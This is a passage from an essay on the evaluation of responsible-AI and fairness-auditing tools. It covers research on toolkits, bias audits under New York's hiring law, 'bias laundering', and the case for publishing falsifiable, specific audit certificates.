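A certificate is supposed to lead to better decisions about people, but there is little evidence on whether the tools behind it do so. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools. Most evaluations tested usability, such as whether developers found a toolkit clear and convenient, and few tested whether it changed what the developers built.

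A convenient tool can be harmful. A developer may easily get a fairness score of 100 from a method that ignores refusal rates. A useful experiment would give some teams a toolkit and others none, then compare how often their finished models refuse qualified people in each demographic group. Measuring the result with the toolkit's own score would only show that the teams had learned to raise that score.

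In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) came closer to observing practice by asking 30 practitioners to develop a model and studying how they dealt with possible harms. The toolkits helped in some ways but could also narrow practitioners' attention to the metrics on offer. The study can't show how common each effect is in companies, where deadlines and managers also influence what developers do.

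*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) draws on interviews with 35 audit practitioners and a catalogue of hundreds of tools. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues found many tools for evaluating systems against a standard, but much less support for discovering harms or getting anyone to act on the results. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) also describes harm discovery as underserved. It observes that prominent audits concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, and that established methods rely on numerical disparities and thresholds. An auditor who starts from a list of metrics will find only the problems those metrics measure.

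Software can reduce the cost of a required audit without improving the requirement. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that automates the calculations for New York's law. They sell auditing services, so they have an interest in the law's success, yet they warn of problems with the reliability of the data, the groups it includes and the impact ratios. A ratio calculated on pooled data would be just as misleading if the calculation were automated.

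Auditors can also examine the results of the hiring process instead of the tool. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) follows candidates through several stages of recruitment at a public employment agency. This can catch disparities that arise after the software makes its recommendations, but it requires the agency's records.

### Whether an imperfect certificate is better than none

Ragnedda and Ruiu make one of the stronger cases against relying on audits. They describe "bias laundering", in which an institution makes a political choice about what to predict, technicians turn that choice into a target, and an audit gives the result authority with the public. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. For example, a hospital could have published excellent scores for the algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical need.

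Besides asking who chose the target, they want every important audit to identify who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and how people can contest a decision. These are good questions, but answering them can become a formality too. Recording which manager chose a target can improve the target only if someone has the authority to reject it.

Weak certificates can also discourage better checks. An employer with a clean report from its vendor may see no reason to examine hiring for its own positions, and rejected applicants may find it harder to persuade anyone that something is wrong. The worst systems may gain the most from a certificate when the company being audited can choose the groups, the file and the auditor.

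Even a poor audit leaves records that other people can check. The comptroller's staff could find potential problems in 32 audits only because employers had published them. The Stanford researchers could recalculate the ratios for each position because pymetrics had kept its scores and many applicants had stated their race. Without a legal duty, such data could easily disappear. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

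Abolishing weak audits would also leave most employers with no audit rather than a better one. The case for keeping them is therefore fairly strong where the results must be published, and much weaker where a company can display a badge and keep the figures private. New York's law requires publication, but its narrow scope and poor enforcement have wasted much of that advantage.

A certificate would mislead fewer people if it made a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. The lender's certificate might state that a named auditor ran version 4 of the model on all 6,000 car-loan applications from the third quarter of 2026. It would report that the model approved 60% of 3,000 men and 53% of 3,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 0.92. It would also state that the auditor did not test other types of loan, later versions of the model or what loan officers did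 with its recommendations.
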